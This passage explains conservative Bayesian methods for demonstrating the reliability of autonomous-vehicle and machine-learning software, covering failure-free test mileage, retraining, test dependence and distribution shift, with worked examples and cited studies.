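Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues applied their theorem to this question. The developers' goal was a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate, which is 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table gives the required mileage for different levels of prior confidence that the cars meet this goal, with the values for 50%, 94% and 95% calculated from the formula.

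| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| No prior (Kalra and Paddock) | 275 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Prior knowledge can cut the required mileage by three quarters, but a conservative assessor with little faith in the design needs more miles than someone who uses no prior. The required mileage becomes practical for less demanding targets. An assessor who has 90% confidence before testing in a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per mile needs about 830 failure-free miles to support a claim of 10⁻³, compared with about 3,000 by the zero-failure formula.

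A single death greatly changes the result. The theorem also covers failures, but it then needs a floor, a failure rate that the assessor is certain no car can beat. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since even a car with perfect software can have a tire or engine fail on the highway. After one death, the worst prior puts the good car's failure rate at this floor instead of at the goal. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so the observed death counts heavily against the belief that the car is good.

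With 90% prior confidence, one death raises the theorem's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The ordinary confidence bound requires 435 million miles with one death. If the assessor raises the floor to 10⁻¹², the theorem's requirement falls to about 920 million miles. The choice of floor thus changes the requirement by more than 600 million miles, though an assessor might make it without much thought because both values are far below any rate that matters to the public.

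### A learned monitor with two kinds of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies CBI to a classifier that checks a car's planned maneuvers and either allows them or intervenes. The classifier can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. The assessor is 90% confident that the classifier fails on at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions. Suppose it makes 9 × 10¹¹ decisions without a failure and then fails once. How many more failure-free decisions would restore the assessor's 95% confidence in the failure-rate limit supported before that failure?

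- If the assessor doesn't know which kind of failure it was, about 10¹⁰.
- If the assessor knows the kind and has set a floor for each kind separately, about 10¹³.
- If the assessor knows the kind but has set a floor only for the total failure rate, no number is enough.

In the last case, the worst prior can rule out unnecessary interventions by a good monitor, so a single one would prove that the monitor is not good. An assessor who only counts failures gets a much more optimistic answer, even though this approach may seem cautious. If the log does not record the kinds of failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of kinds and reporting the lowest.

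The example demonstrates the method but does not certify any monitor, because the sample log is synthetic and the targets are illustrative. One car making ten decisions per second would take about 2,900 years to make 9 × 10¹¹ decisions. The calculation also assumes that labels are correct and decisions are independent, though Salako and Zhao showed that CBI can include doubt about independence as a further belief. The results apply only until the next significant update, which Salako and Muhammad say can be either further training or a changed decision threshold.

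### What the old model's record is worth after retraining

Developers retrain their networks often, so most of a fleet's mileage comes from versions no longer on the road. Discarding this evidence after each update is safe but wasteful. Regulators already accept some arguments from older systems. European railways ask whether a new system is "globally at least equivalent" to the existing one, and medical device makers argue that theirs is "substantially equivalent". In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note that engineers have long used such arguments, mainly for hardware, and that they are harder to make for software. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao derive confidence bounds for such arguments, including "proven in use" arguments.

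Zhao and colleagues work out one case in detail. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim above. The assessor believes with probability φ that the new version is no worse. The worst prior then has three points:

- With probability 1 − φ, the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the claim.
- With probability 1 − θ, both versions just miss it.
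- With the remaining probability, φ + θ − 1, both versions just meet the developers' goal.

If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, nothing remains for the last point and the worst-case confidence is zero. The table shows how many miles the new version must drive without a death, and how likely it is to do so if the assessor is wrong and the new version causes ten times as many deaths per mile as human drivers.

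| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Chance that the dangerous version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 99% | 19 million | 13% |
| 80% | 170 million | about 1 in 100 million |

An assessor who is certain that a new version is an improvement has no protection against being wrong. If the assessor has even 1% doubt, they must run a test that a dangerous version would probably fail.

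The retrained version needs 170 million miles, whereas the old one needed only 69 million. The lower figure relied on 90% confidence that the version under test met the goal, and the assessor has no such direct belief about the retrained version. The old version's record still reduces the requirement, which would be 275 million miles without any prior. However, more miles by the old version would lower the 170 million only to about 160 million. Beyond that, the requirement rises again, because an extremely good record makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is worse.

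A long history of improvement does not justify a φ close to 1. Zhao and colleagues point out that an individual update can make a system worse even if the overall trend is good, and that a forecast based on the trend will not reflect a bad update until failures occur. Human takeovers in road tests are also a poor measure of the trend, since drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger.

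Running both detectors on the same images gives more direct evidence, but often only a little. Suppose the old detector misses 30 of 10,000 signs and the retrained one misses 25, with 10 signs missed by both. Of the 35 signs that only one detector missed, the retrained detector missed 15. With a uniform prior on its share of such misses, the probability that the retrained detector is no worse than the old one is about 80%. This figure applies only to images from the same distribution as the test images, and it would be too high if the developers had used the test images to choose the retrained detector.

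### Where a prior for a neural network could come from

The 90% in these examples is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what share turned out to be good enough after long use. They expect the strongest support to come from a separate safety system without machine learning, such as a simple monitor that stops the car. Engineers can verify that system by conventional methods. Its reliability is then evidence about the whole vehicle, but not about how often the camera network itself fails.

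For a learned classifier, Salako and Muhammad list independent tests, robustness analyses, the quality of development and experience with comparable systems as earlier evidence. Experts would turn this evidence into a probability through a formal interview procedure, as experts did for US nuclear risk assessments. The assessor must not count the same evidence twice. If a test on 5,000 images influenced the experts' probability, those images cannot also be among the *n* cases in the formula.

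Experts could consider dataset properties in the same way when setting the prior. An audit may show that the data cover every road type and that the labels are accurate, but no formula turns these findings into a probability that the pfd is below 10⁻³. Estimating that probability would require a track record of detectors trained on similarly audited data. By the zero-failure formula, 29 such detectors, all with a pfd below 10⁻³, would show at 95% confidence that at least 90% of the population meets the limit. Engineers would have to measure each of the 29 in use, which takes about 3,000 failure-free cases per detector at 95% confidence. They would also have to argue that the new detector belongs to the same population, despite its different architecture, training procedure or camera.

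For conventional software, Daniels and Tudor quote guidance that leaves out methods for predicting reliability from development measures, such as program structure or the rate at which developers find defects, because the methods available at the time did not give trustworthy results. Dataset measures would need better evidence than those methods had before they could support an estimate of the failure rate.

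The belief that a detector is imperfect is easier to justify. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which every detector made errors, as evidence that the failure rate has a lower bound above zero. But this lower bound cannot reduce the amount of failure-free testing required.

### The judgment inside the number

A skeptic can object that CBI presents an opinion as a calculation. In the road-testing example, 69 million miles raise the confidence only from 90% to 95%. The assessor supplies the other 90 points, and an assessor who starts at 95% can approve the car without any road testing. A company that has driven 18 million miles can also work backward and find that it needs an expert who starts at 94%.

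Defenders of the method reply that these judgments influence decisions anyway. Bishop and colleagues write that when the regulators of Sizewell B accepted a failure probability of 10⁻³, it was unclear how confident the assessor was in that figure or how confident the regulator needed to be. If the assessor states 90% confidence, the regulator can challenge that specific figure. Zhao and colleagues add that even a disappointing result is useful, because it shows which evidence is missing.

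The reply answers the objection that a judgment is hidden in the number, but the judgment can still be wrong. The method is conservative only relative to the stated beliefs and the statistical model, so an overconfident expert will still get an overconfident result. Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend repeating the calculation for every value that informed people might defend. If the developer's expert says 90% and the regulator's expert says 50%, the car needs 69 million miles without a death by the first figure and 273 million by the second. The two sides can then argue about the evidence behind those percentages.

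## What a failure-free test shows when independence is in doubt

A developer and a regulator may agree on every prior percentage and still both be wrong to assume that test outcomes are independent. Most of the calculations so far make that assumption, though an assessor can rarely be certain of it. Salako and Zhao also treat independence as uncertain. In their analysis, a long enough test without failures can lower the assessor's confidence in the component.

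### A joint belief about failure and persistence

The analysis again uses the Klotz model, now with *x* as the pfd. If the persistence *r* is higher than *x*, failures cluster and so do successes (positive dependence). If *r* is lower, failures and successes alternate more often than they would if independent (negative dependence). The assessor knows neither *x* nor *r*, so the prior has to cover both.

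As in other forms of CBI, the assessor states only a few beliefs, here four pieces of prior knowledge:

1. a continuous distribution for the pfd alone, such as a Beta distribution;
2. the probability φ₁ that the tests are negatively dependent;
3. the probability φ₂ that they are positively dependent;
4. confidence, before testing, that the pfd is at most the claimed limit *b*. This must be at least φ₁ and at most 1 − φ₂.

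The theorem identifies the joint prior that fits these beliefs but leaves the least confidence that the pfd is within the limit after *n* failure-free tests. The first belief fixes the distribution of the pfd, so the possible priors differ only in which persistence goes with which pfd. In the worst prior, the whole doubt φ₂ falls on unacceptable pfds with *r* = 1, which makes a failure-free record as likely as possible for a bad component. The doubt φ₁ falls on acceptable pfds with *r* = 0, which makes such a record slightly less likely for a good component. The tests are independent everywhere else. The fourth belief ensures that each side of the limit has enough prior probability to hold the doubt placed there.

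The worst prior also places the doubt about independence on the unacceptable pfds for which *r* = 1 makes the most difference. With a limit of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 tests, φ₂ = 5% and a Beta(1, 10,000) distribution for the pfd, the doubt falls on pfds above about 3 × 10⁻⁴. A component with a pfd of 3 × 10⁻⁴ would pass 10,000 independent tests only 5% of the time, but would almost always pass if *r* = 1. In longer tests, the doubt falls on pfds closer to the limit.

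### Confidence that rises and then falls

The numerical study uses a limit of 10⁻⁴, which is a target from the Sizewell B reactor. It considers three assessors, each with a different Beta distribution for the pfd. All three distributions have a mean of 10⁻⁴, and each assessor assigns 5% probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence. Salako and Zhao plot the resulting confidence as curves. The table gives values calculated from their theorem.

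| Prior for the pfd | Confidence in 10⁻⁴ before testing | Highest conservative confidence | After 100,000 failure-free tests | Tests until confidence falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20,000) | 59% | 76%, after about 20,000 tests | 36% | about 69,000 |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 63% | 83%, after about 22,000 tests | 65% | about 190,000 |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 83% | 93%, after about 28,000 tests | 93% | about 10¹⁶ |

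If the same assessors assumed independence, all three would be more than 99.99% confident after 100,000 tests. The assumption makes little difference early on. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the second assessor would be 67% confident with the assumption and 66% confident without it. By 22,000 tests, the figures are 96% and 83%.

Salako and Zhao prove that conservative confidence eventually falls to zero for any φ₂ above zero. This limit can matter little in practice, as the last column shows. The third assessor's confidence would fall to 50% only after 10¹⁶ tests, because that assessor's Beta distribution gives a 26% probability that the pfd is below 10⁻⁹. A very long run of tests without a failure is less surprising to someone who already believes that the component may be nearly perfect.

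Doubt about negative dependence has no visible effect on the curves. A component that fails on one demand in 10,000 rarely fails twice in a row even when its tests are independent, so lowering *r* from 10⁻⁴ to 0 barely changes the chance of a failure-free test. It multiplies that chance by about e^(−*nx*²), a reduction of about 0.1% for 100,000 tests.

### Why a clean record can count against a component

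A simpler example with only three possibilities shows the mechanism. The component is either good, with a pfd of 10⁻⁵, or bad, with a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The assessor gives a 5% chance that both the component is bad and the tests all have the same outcome.

| Possibility | Before testing | After 20,000 passes | After 300,000 passes | After 1,000,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good component, independent tests | 75% | 92% | 43% | 0.07% |
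| Bad component, independent tests | 20% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Bad component, *r* = 1 | 5% | 7.5% | 57% | 99.93% |

1. The first 20,000 tests nearly rule out the bad component with independent tests, which would have passed them only 2% of the time. Confidence in the good component rises.
2. But a good component isn't perfect. In 300,000 independent tests it should fail about three times, and it has only a 5% chance of not failing at all.
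3. With *r* = 1, the bad component passes with probability 1 − *x*, or 99.98%, whether the test has ten cases or a million.
4. The record therefore becomes less and less likely under the first possibility and stays just as likely under the third. Eventually the third is the best explanation left.

The same reasoning gives a rough formula for the curves in the study. Once the test has ruled out bad components whose tests are independent, confidence is about *G*/(*G* + φ₂), where *G* is the prior probability that the component meets the limit and passes all *n* tests. For the second assessor, *G* is 9.1% after 100,000 tests, so confidence is about 9.1/(9.1 + 5), which gives the 65% in the table.

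In practice, *r* = 1 stands for problems with the test. The cases may all have been easy, by chance or because the procedure that generates them never produces an input on which the component fails, or the scoring may overlook failures.

Taken literally, though, *r* = 1 describes a component that fails on every demand or on none. If it passed the first demand, it would never fail in that sequence, which is enough for anyone who only needs the sequence to continue. The doubt matters when use differs from the test, for instance in another city, or when the recorded passes were not real passes. Salako and Zhao suggest studying whether other measures, such as the probability of future failure-free operation, are more or less sensitive to doubts about independence.

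Two older papers report related results. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modeled an assessor who combines failure-free tests with a formal verification but doubts both the specification and the test oracle (the means of deciding whether an output is correct). In one plausible example, adding the verification cut the doubt about the pfd to a third. When the assessor held other beliefs, a fully successful verification lowered confidence. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that in archaeology, in court and in tests for prime numbers, unanimous evidence can reduce confidence once the analysis allows for a systemic failure.

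### Possible perfection and observed failures

Salako and Zhao state several limits of the theorem. It covers only tests without failures and requires a continuous distribution for the pfd, so it cannot account for a belief that the software has no faults. It treats all failures alike. It also assumes that each outcome depends only on the one before and that the strength of this dependence stays constant, which excludes software updates and seasonal changes in the weather. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggested that allowing for a chance of zero faults would bring the conservative figure much closer to the one under independence.

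Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), works this out. It replaces the continuous distribution with a single belief, for example 70% confidence that a reactor protection system has no faults. A fault-free system never fails, so *G* can't fall below 70%, and failure-free tests no longer undermine confidence. But they do not lead to certainty either. If θ is the prior confidence in zero faults, conservative confidence approaches

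θ / (θ + (1 − *b*)φ₂).

With θ = 70% and φ₂ = 5%, the limit is 93%. However many tests are run, the assessor can reach 99% only if φ₂ is below about 0.7%. More failure-free tests of the same kind cannot show whether the system is perfect or the testing would never have revealed a fault.

If the assessor believes that the pfd is very low but not zero, a small doubt about independence can greatly raise the upper bound on the pfd. In one example from the follow-up, Salako and Zhao assume 100,000 failure-free tests and a belief about a pfd of 10⁻⁵. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. A probability of only 0.35% that the tests are positively dependent raises the bound to about 0.1, some 2,000 times as high. This happens because the failure-free record raises the probability of dependence above the 1% that a claim at 99% confidence allows.

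The follow-up also covers tests with failures, and a few failures can increase confidence. If *r* were exactly 1, the component would have either failed every test or passed every test, so one failure among many successes rules that out. In the self-driving car example, a failure is a fatal event and the claim is a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per mile. Conservative confidence in that claim eventually falls if there are no failures but can approach certainty if there are a few. Reaching that confidence with failures takes a much longer test, because each additional failure adds considerably to the mileage needed, and consecutive failures add more than isolated ones.

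Failures don't help an assessor whose prior beliefs are too weak. If the failures are isolated and the assessor thinks positive dependence is at least as probable as the developers having met their goal, conservative confidence is zero however many more successes follow. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to gather stronger evidence before they start such a test.

Later work removes some of the limits, but not all in the same analysis. The general solution that Salako and Muhammad published in 2025 covers tests with failures but again assumes independence. Their 2026 analysis of a driving monitor includes a check using a Markov model with separate probabilities for false alarms and missed dangers. It takes the labels as correct, so it does not account for doubt about the scoring.

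### What this means for sensor data

For consecutive camera frames, positive dependence is close to certain. The theorem's fourth condition then fails, because a φ₂ near 100% leaves no room for confidence in the limit. The follow-up covers such strong doubts and shows that, even if the system may be fault-free, conservative confidence stays almost exactly at θ however many failure-free frames the engineers add. This is because the assessor has stated only that *r* is greater than *x*, so the worst-case prior can have *r* = 1.

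Choosing a larger unit helps. Salako and Muhammad treat each decision of the driving monitor as one case, not each camera or lidar sample, and concede that successive decisions may still be linked. If a case for the stop-sign detector were one encounter with a sign, and successive cases came from different drives, positive dependence would be possible but no longer nearly certain.

Most camera detectors also fail occasionally in a large test, so the test usually rules out the extreme case of *r* = 1. But the model treats all failures alike, so a few missed bent signs count as evidence against every kind of hidden dependence. The test may still contain no faded signs, or the annotators may have missed the same faded signs as the detector.

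### Evidence that limits persistence

If *r* is capped below 1, a bad component can no longer pass an unlimited number of tests. In the example with three possibilities, if the assessor can show that *r* is at most 0.9, the bad component with dependent tests has only a 0.25% chance of passing 300,000 of them, and confidence in the good component is 99.7% instead of 43%. The cap must be below 0.95 to prevent the eventual fall in confidence, so a cap of 0.99 would not be enough. This is because new failures of the bad component begin at a rate of about (1 − *r*) · 2 × 10⁻⁴ per test, which must exceed the good component's rate of 10⁻⁵.

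Failures that end quickly are the most direct evidence that *r* is low. If a success follows each of *s* failures, the 95% upper bound on *r* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*s*), which is 0.95 for one failure and 0.63 for three. When the detector under test has not failed, engineers can run an earlier or deliberately weakened version through the same cases. They must then assume that failures of the detector under test would last no longer than failures of that version.

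Such a run also checks whether the test can reveal failures. Suppose engineers know from other data that the weakened detector misses 1% of signs in normal use. On 10,000 test signs, it should produce about 100 recorded failures. If it produces only ten, the test signs are easier to detect than those in normal use, or some misses are being scored as detections.

Engineers can check the scoring separately by inserting outputs they know to be wrong. If the scorers flag all 300 inserted outputs without knowing which they are, they overlook at most 1% of such failures, at 95% confidence. The 1% applies only to the kinds of failure the engineers thought to insert. Some misses look correct to every annotator, for example when a sign is too faded to recognize in the image. Finding these requires an independent source of truth, such as a survey of where the signs stand.

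Varying the conditions makes it less likely that all cases were easy for the same reason. Engineers can draw successive cases from different streets, days, cars and cameras, and have more than one team label them. Shuffling the frames of a single drive would break up the runs of failures and make *r* look small, but every frame would still come from the same street in the same weather.

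## When field inputs differ from the test data

A distribution shift can remain even when the test cases are varied, independent and correctly labeled. Researchers distinguish several kinds of shift. Most change the frequencies *Q* in the formula *x* = Σ *Q(i)* · *f(i)*, but a change in what counts as the right answer changes *f*.

- The inputs change, but the right answer for each input stays the same (covariate shift). A fleet that engineers tested mostly by day starts to drive at night, which *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats as a typical case.
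- The class frequencies change (label shift). Suppose a detector misses 1% of stop signs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of images without one. If it moves from highways, where 1% of images contain a stop sign, to residential streets, where 10% do, its failures per image rise from 0.11% to 0.19%, though every sign looks the same as before.
- The relation between input and label changes (concept shift). A round sign reading 50 means 50 km/h in France and 50 mph in Britain, so software that reads the sign correctly in Calais can be wrong in Dover.
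- A condition is missing from the test set. The engineers recorded all their images in summer, and then it snows. This is an extreme change of inputs, and reweighting the test results to the fleet's known profile cannot correct for it, because there are no results from snow to reweight.

### How far the failure rate can move

Let *G(i)* be the probability of input *i* in the test and *Q(i)* its probability in use. As long as the right answers stay the same, the two failure probabilities differ by

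*x_field* − *x_test* = Σ (*Q(i)* − *G(i)*) · *f(i)*.

Since *f(i)* is either 0 or 1, this sum is largest when the component fails on exactly the inputs that are more common in use than in the test. The sum then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. The failure probabilities cannot differ by more than this distance, and no smaller limit is possible without knowing which inputs the component fails on. If some right answers also change, the limit increases by the share of inputs affected, as in Tian's version of the bound for trained classifiers in *Lecture 2* (2024).

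The fleet meets every fifth sign in snow, but only 1% of the test images showed snow. If the weather is the only difference, the distance is 0.19, so a test failure rate of 0.3% guarantees only a field failure rate of at most 19.3%. The actual rate was 2.2%, because the detector failed on 10% of snowy signs rather than all of them.

If engineers want to carry a strict claim, such as a pfd of 10⁻⁵, from the test distribution to the field without further assumptions, the two distributions must match to within about 10⁻⁵. At a distance of 10⁻⁵, the pfd in the field is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, but at a distance of 10⁻³ it could be about 10⁻³, a hundred times the figure established on the test distribution.

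Limiting the ratio of each input's probability in use to its probability in the test helps much more than limiting the total variation distance. If no input is more than twice as likely in use as in the test, each input contributes at most twice as much to the pfd in use. A pfd of 10⁻⁵ in the test then becomes at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ in use, even if the total variation distance is large. But the limit must hold for every input, not just for broad categories such as "rain". It fails if even one condition that occurs in use is missing from the test, because that condition's probability in the test is zero.

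Suppose a condition missing from the test data makes up 0.1% of field inputs, and the detector fails on 10% of them. This adds 0.001 × 0.10 = 10⁻⁴ to the pfd, for a total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the measured 10⁻⁵. Establishing the 10⁻⁵ figure at 95% confidence took about 300,000 failure-free test cases. The same number of cases drawn from the field would have included about 300 with the missing condition, and the detector would have failed on about 30 of those.

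### Checking that nothing is missing

Engineers could look for conditions missing from the test data by examining a sample of field inputs. If *n* independent inputs contain nothing new, the rule of three limits the share of field inputs that are of new kinds to about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 30,000 inputs, a new kind could still make up 10⁻⁴ of field inputs. If the detector always failed on that kind, the failure rate would rise by 10⁻⁴, ten times the target of 10⁻⁵. Reducing the limit to 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 inputs, as many as the original test. Engineers with that many field inputs would learn more by labeling them and running the detector on them, which measures the failure rate directly.

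The sample also has to be independent. A hundred cars, each passing five signs an hour around the clock, would pass 300,000 signs in 25 days, but if they did this in July, the sample would include no snow. The examiners must also recognize new kinds of input. If they check only weather, lighting and road type, they will miss a new reflective coating on the signs, even if it confuses the camera.

Comparing the two sets of images statistically does not avoid the problem. Two finite collections of photographs almost never share an image, so if each is treated as a distribution, the total variation distance between them is 1, even when both come from the same streets. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can accurately estimate this distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They add that it is also stricter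 than necessary, because it covers sets of inputs on which no classifier of the kind in question would err.

### A bound that uses unlabeled field images

Ordinary generalization bounds don't cover a change of distribution. According to *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), they fail because Hoeffding's inequality no longer holds. Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn from one distribution and work on another, and its best-known bound comes from Ben-David and colleagues. It applies to yes/no classifiers from a class *H*. Let *ε_S(h)* be the error of classifier *h* on the source distribution, here the one behind the test set, and *ε_T(h)* its error on the target distribution, here the field. Then

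*ε_T(h)* ≤ *ε_S(h)* + *D* + λ.

Two classifiers from *H* may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other, and *D* is the largest difference between their disagreement rates on source and field inputs for any such pair. (The paper writes *D* as half of the *H*Δ*H*-divergence.) The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates on the two distributions for *h\**, the classifier in *H* with the lowest such sum.

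1. On a field input, *h* can be wrong only if *h\** is wrong or the two disagree. So *ε_T(h)* is at most *ε_T(h\*)* plus their disagreement in the field.
2. By the definition of *D*, their disagreement in the field is at most *D* higher than on the source distribution.
3. On the source distribution, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most *ε_S(h)* + *ε_S(h\*)* of the time. Adding everything up gives the bound, with λ = *ε_S(h\*)* + *ε_T(h\*)*.

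Engineers can estimate *D* without labels by marking each image as "test" or "field" and training a second classifier to tell the two apart. The less it succeeds, the closer the distributions are. However, finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, and a worse one makes the distributions look closer than they are. The estimate also needs a large allowance for sampling error. For a class with a VC dimension of 11, such as linear rules on ten measurements, and 10,000 unlabeled images from each distribution, the allowance is about 60 percentage points at δ = 5%. Reducing it to 10⁻⁵ would take more than 100 trillion images.

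The term λ includes an error rate in the field, so nobody can estimate it without field labels. Consider a classifier that sees only round signs reading 50 and must decide whether a car may drive at 70 km/h. The answer is no in France, where the sign means 50 km/h, but yes in Britain, where it means 50 mph, or about 80 km/h. If the photographs look alike, *D* is zero. A classifier trained in France can also have zero source error, and it will then be wrong on every sign in Britain. The bound is still correct, because any classifier's error rates in the two countries add up to 100%, so λ = 1. But an analyst with only unlabeled British photographs would have no evidence that λ is large.

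Assuming a small λ is more reasonable when signs mean the same everywhere and only the weather changes. Even then, a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would require some classifier with a combined error below 10⁻⁵. Showing this at 95% confidence would take at least 300,000 labeled field images, by the zero-failure formula. Ben-David and colleagues state that their bound is relative to the best joint classifier, not absolute, because they make no strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related.

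Some training methods try to reduce *D* by making training and field images look alike inside the network. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that this can be insufficient if no classifier does well on both distributions. Such training can even increase λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which the lowest joint error was much higher with features trained this way than with features from an ordinary pretrained network. A small measured distance may mean that the network has discarded details it needs to tell signs apart.

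### Drops measured on new data

Since theory gives no useful limit, researchers measure how models do on data from elsewhere. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), a well-known early study, changed the data as little as possible. It built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the latter called ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedures with the same image sources and labeling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

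*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* considers three explanations for the drop in accuracy on its new test sets. Sampling error was too small, at about one point for test sets of this size. If years of tuning on the old test sets had inflated the scores, the latest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. The remaining explanation was a difference between the old and new distributions, which the researchers had tried hard to avoid. Keeping only the easiest candidate images almost exactly restored the original ImageNet scores, so small choices in selecting images can shift accuracy by ten points.

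The old and new scores lay close to a straight line. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy was about 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points. If this line held exactly, a model with a perfect score on the old test would still fail on 3.7% of the new images. For ImageNet, the corresponding figure is 9.2%. The extrapolation is rough, since the best CIFAR-10 model scored about two points above the line. A line fitted to models with errors of several percent cannot be used to confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

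Changes in driving conditions can have larger effects. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, which contains fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The table shows the relative loss in mean average precision (mAP) across the five detectors and the share of people missed by two of them, Faster R-CNN and DETR.

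| Condition | Labeled people | Loss in mAP, five detectors | People missed, Faster R-CNN | People missed, DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4,242 | – | 41% | 45% |
| Fog | 238 | 0–3% | 47% | 47% |
| Snow | 778 | 16–24% | 44% | 47% |
| Rain | 1,826 | 19–35% | 52% | 56% |
| Night | 829 | 50–63% | 61% | 69% |

The share of people a detector misses is more relevant to safety than its mAP, and it can rise even when mAP does not fall. In fog, Faster R-CNN's mAP did not fall, but only because its scores for buses and trucks rose, while its score for people fell by 9%. It missed 47% of people instead of 41%, though with 238 people this difference could still be due to chance.

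Some groups are too small to give a precise estimate. Faster R-CNN found nine of the 22 trucks in the night images (41%), compared with 56% of trucks in clear weather. The 95% interval for the night result runs from about 21% to 64%, so this count is not enough to conclude that darkness made the detector miss more trucks. Small samples are common in this field. The Foggy Driving test set has 101 real images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), and a detector with a perfect result on them could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%.

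The experiment by Mahin and colleagues changes the dataset as well as the weather, so different cameras or streets may explain part of the drop in mAP. They probably do not explain most of the drop at night, because mAP hardly fell on the fog images, which also come from ACDC. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* also found a sharp drop from day to night within a single dataset, BDD100K.

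Medical models face a similar change when they move to another hospital. *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models that detect cirrhosis in MRI scans. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 50%. On scans with a contrast agent, the median drop in AUC at a hospital absent from the training data was 19.6 points. The model that had done best on familiar scanners fell from 86.2% to 49.4%, no better than guessing, while another rose from 71.9% to 73.5%. Picking the model with the best old score would have worked in Recht's experiment, where the order of the models hardly changed, but here it would have given engineers one of the worst models for the new hospital.

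Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of the drop came from the new hospital's different mix of disease stages, by reweighting the familiar patients to match that mix. The reweighting alone lowered the median AUC by 6.0 points. The other 13.7 points combine the effects of everything else that changed, including the scanner and the scanning protocol. The new patients were also harder for a radiologist with eight years' experience, whose score fell from 81.8% to 66.7%. Because the new hospital had only 70 patients, most of the estimates for individual models are uncertain. After the correction for disease stage, only three of the eleven models had a loss that sampling error could not explain.

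For chest X-rays, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports AUC losses of 0.2 to 0.3 in the worst pairings of datasets. The area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than 0.5. Precision depends on how common a disease is, so a change in disease frequency may account for part of the larger loss.

A model's performance can drop at a new hospital even if it works just as well on the kinds of patients it was built for. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) grouped patients at outside hospitals by how closely they resembled the development data. Prediction error rose with dissimilarity at every hospital, though more steeply at some than at others. A single average for a new site reflects both how well the model does on familiar kinds of patients and how many unfamiliar ones the site has.

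### Predicting accuracy without field labels

Labeling images is expensive, while collecting unlabeled images from the fleet costs almost nothing. Researchers have therefore tried to predict accuracy from unlabeled data, for instance from how often retrained copies of a network give different predictions. A simpler method averages the network's confidence scores. If the average is 97%, the estimated error rate is 3%. The estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on the new images.

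No method that estimates accuracy from unlabeled data can work for every shift. A program that uses only photographs and network outputs would give the same estimate for the French and the British signs, because its inputs are the same. The true error rates are 0% and 100%, so the estimate must be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two countries. The problem is smaller when the meaning of signs stays the same, but it remains for new kinds of input. With only unlabeled images of snowy signs, an analyst can't tell whether a detector finds all the signs or misses some without assuming something about how its outputs relate to its errors.

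The detectors in the weather study show how such assumptions fail. DETR's average gap between confidence and correctness was 44 points in clear weather and 58 at night, so a correction fitted on clear images would not have been enough. YOLOv8n, the smallest of the five detectors, had a gap of only 1.6 points in clear weather and 1.4 at night. Its confidence remained reliable even as its mAP fell by 58%. However, the gap is averaged only over objects that the detector reported, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector missed.

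Other methods only try to detect that the inputs have changed. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) studied a model that finds tumors in tissue images. At one new site, the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 in all 20 batches of images. Measures of input shift were useful for detecting that the images had changed, but they did not reliably show whether the change would harm the model's performance. For a model that recognizes signs, a small change in the signs' color may cause many failures, even though a new camera that alters every pixel may cause none.

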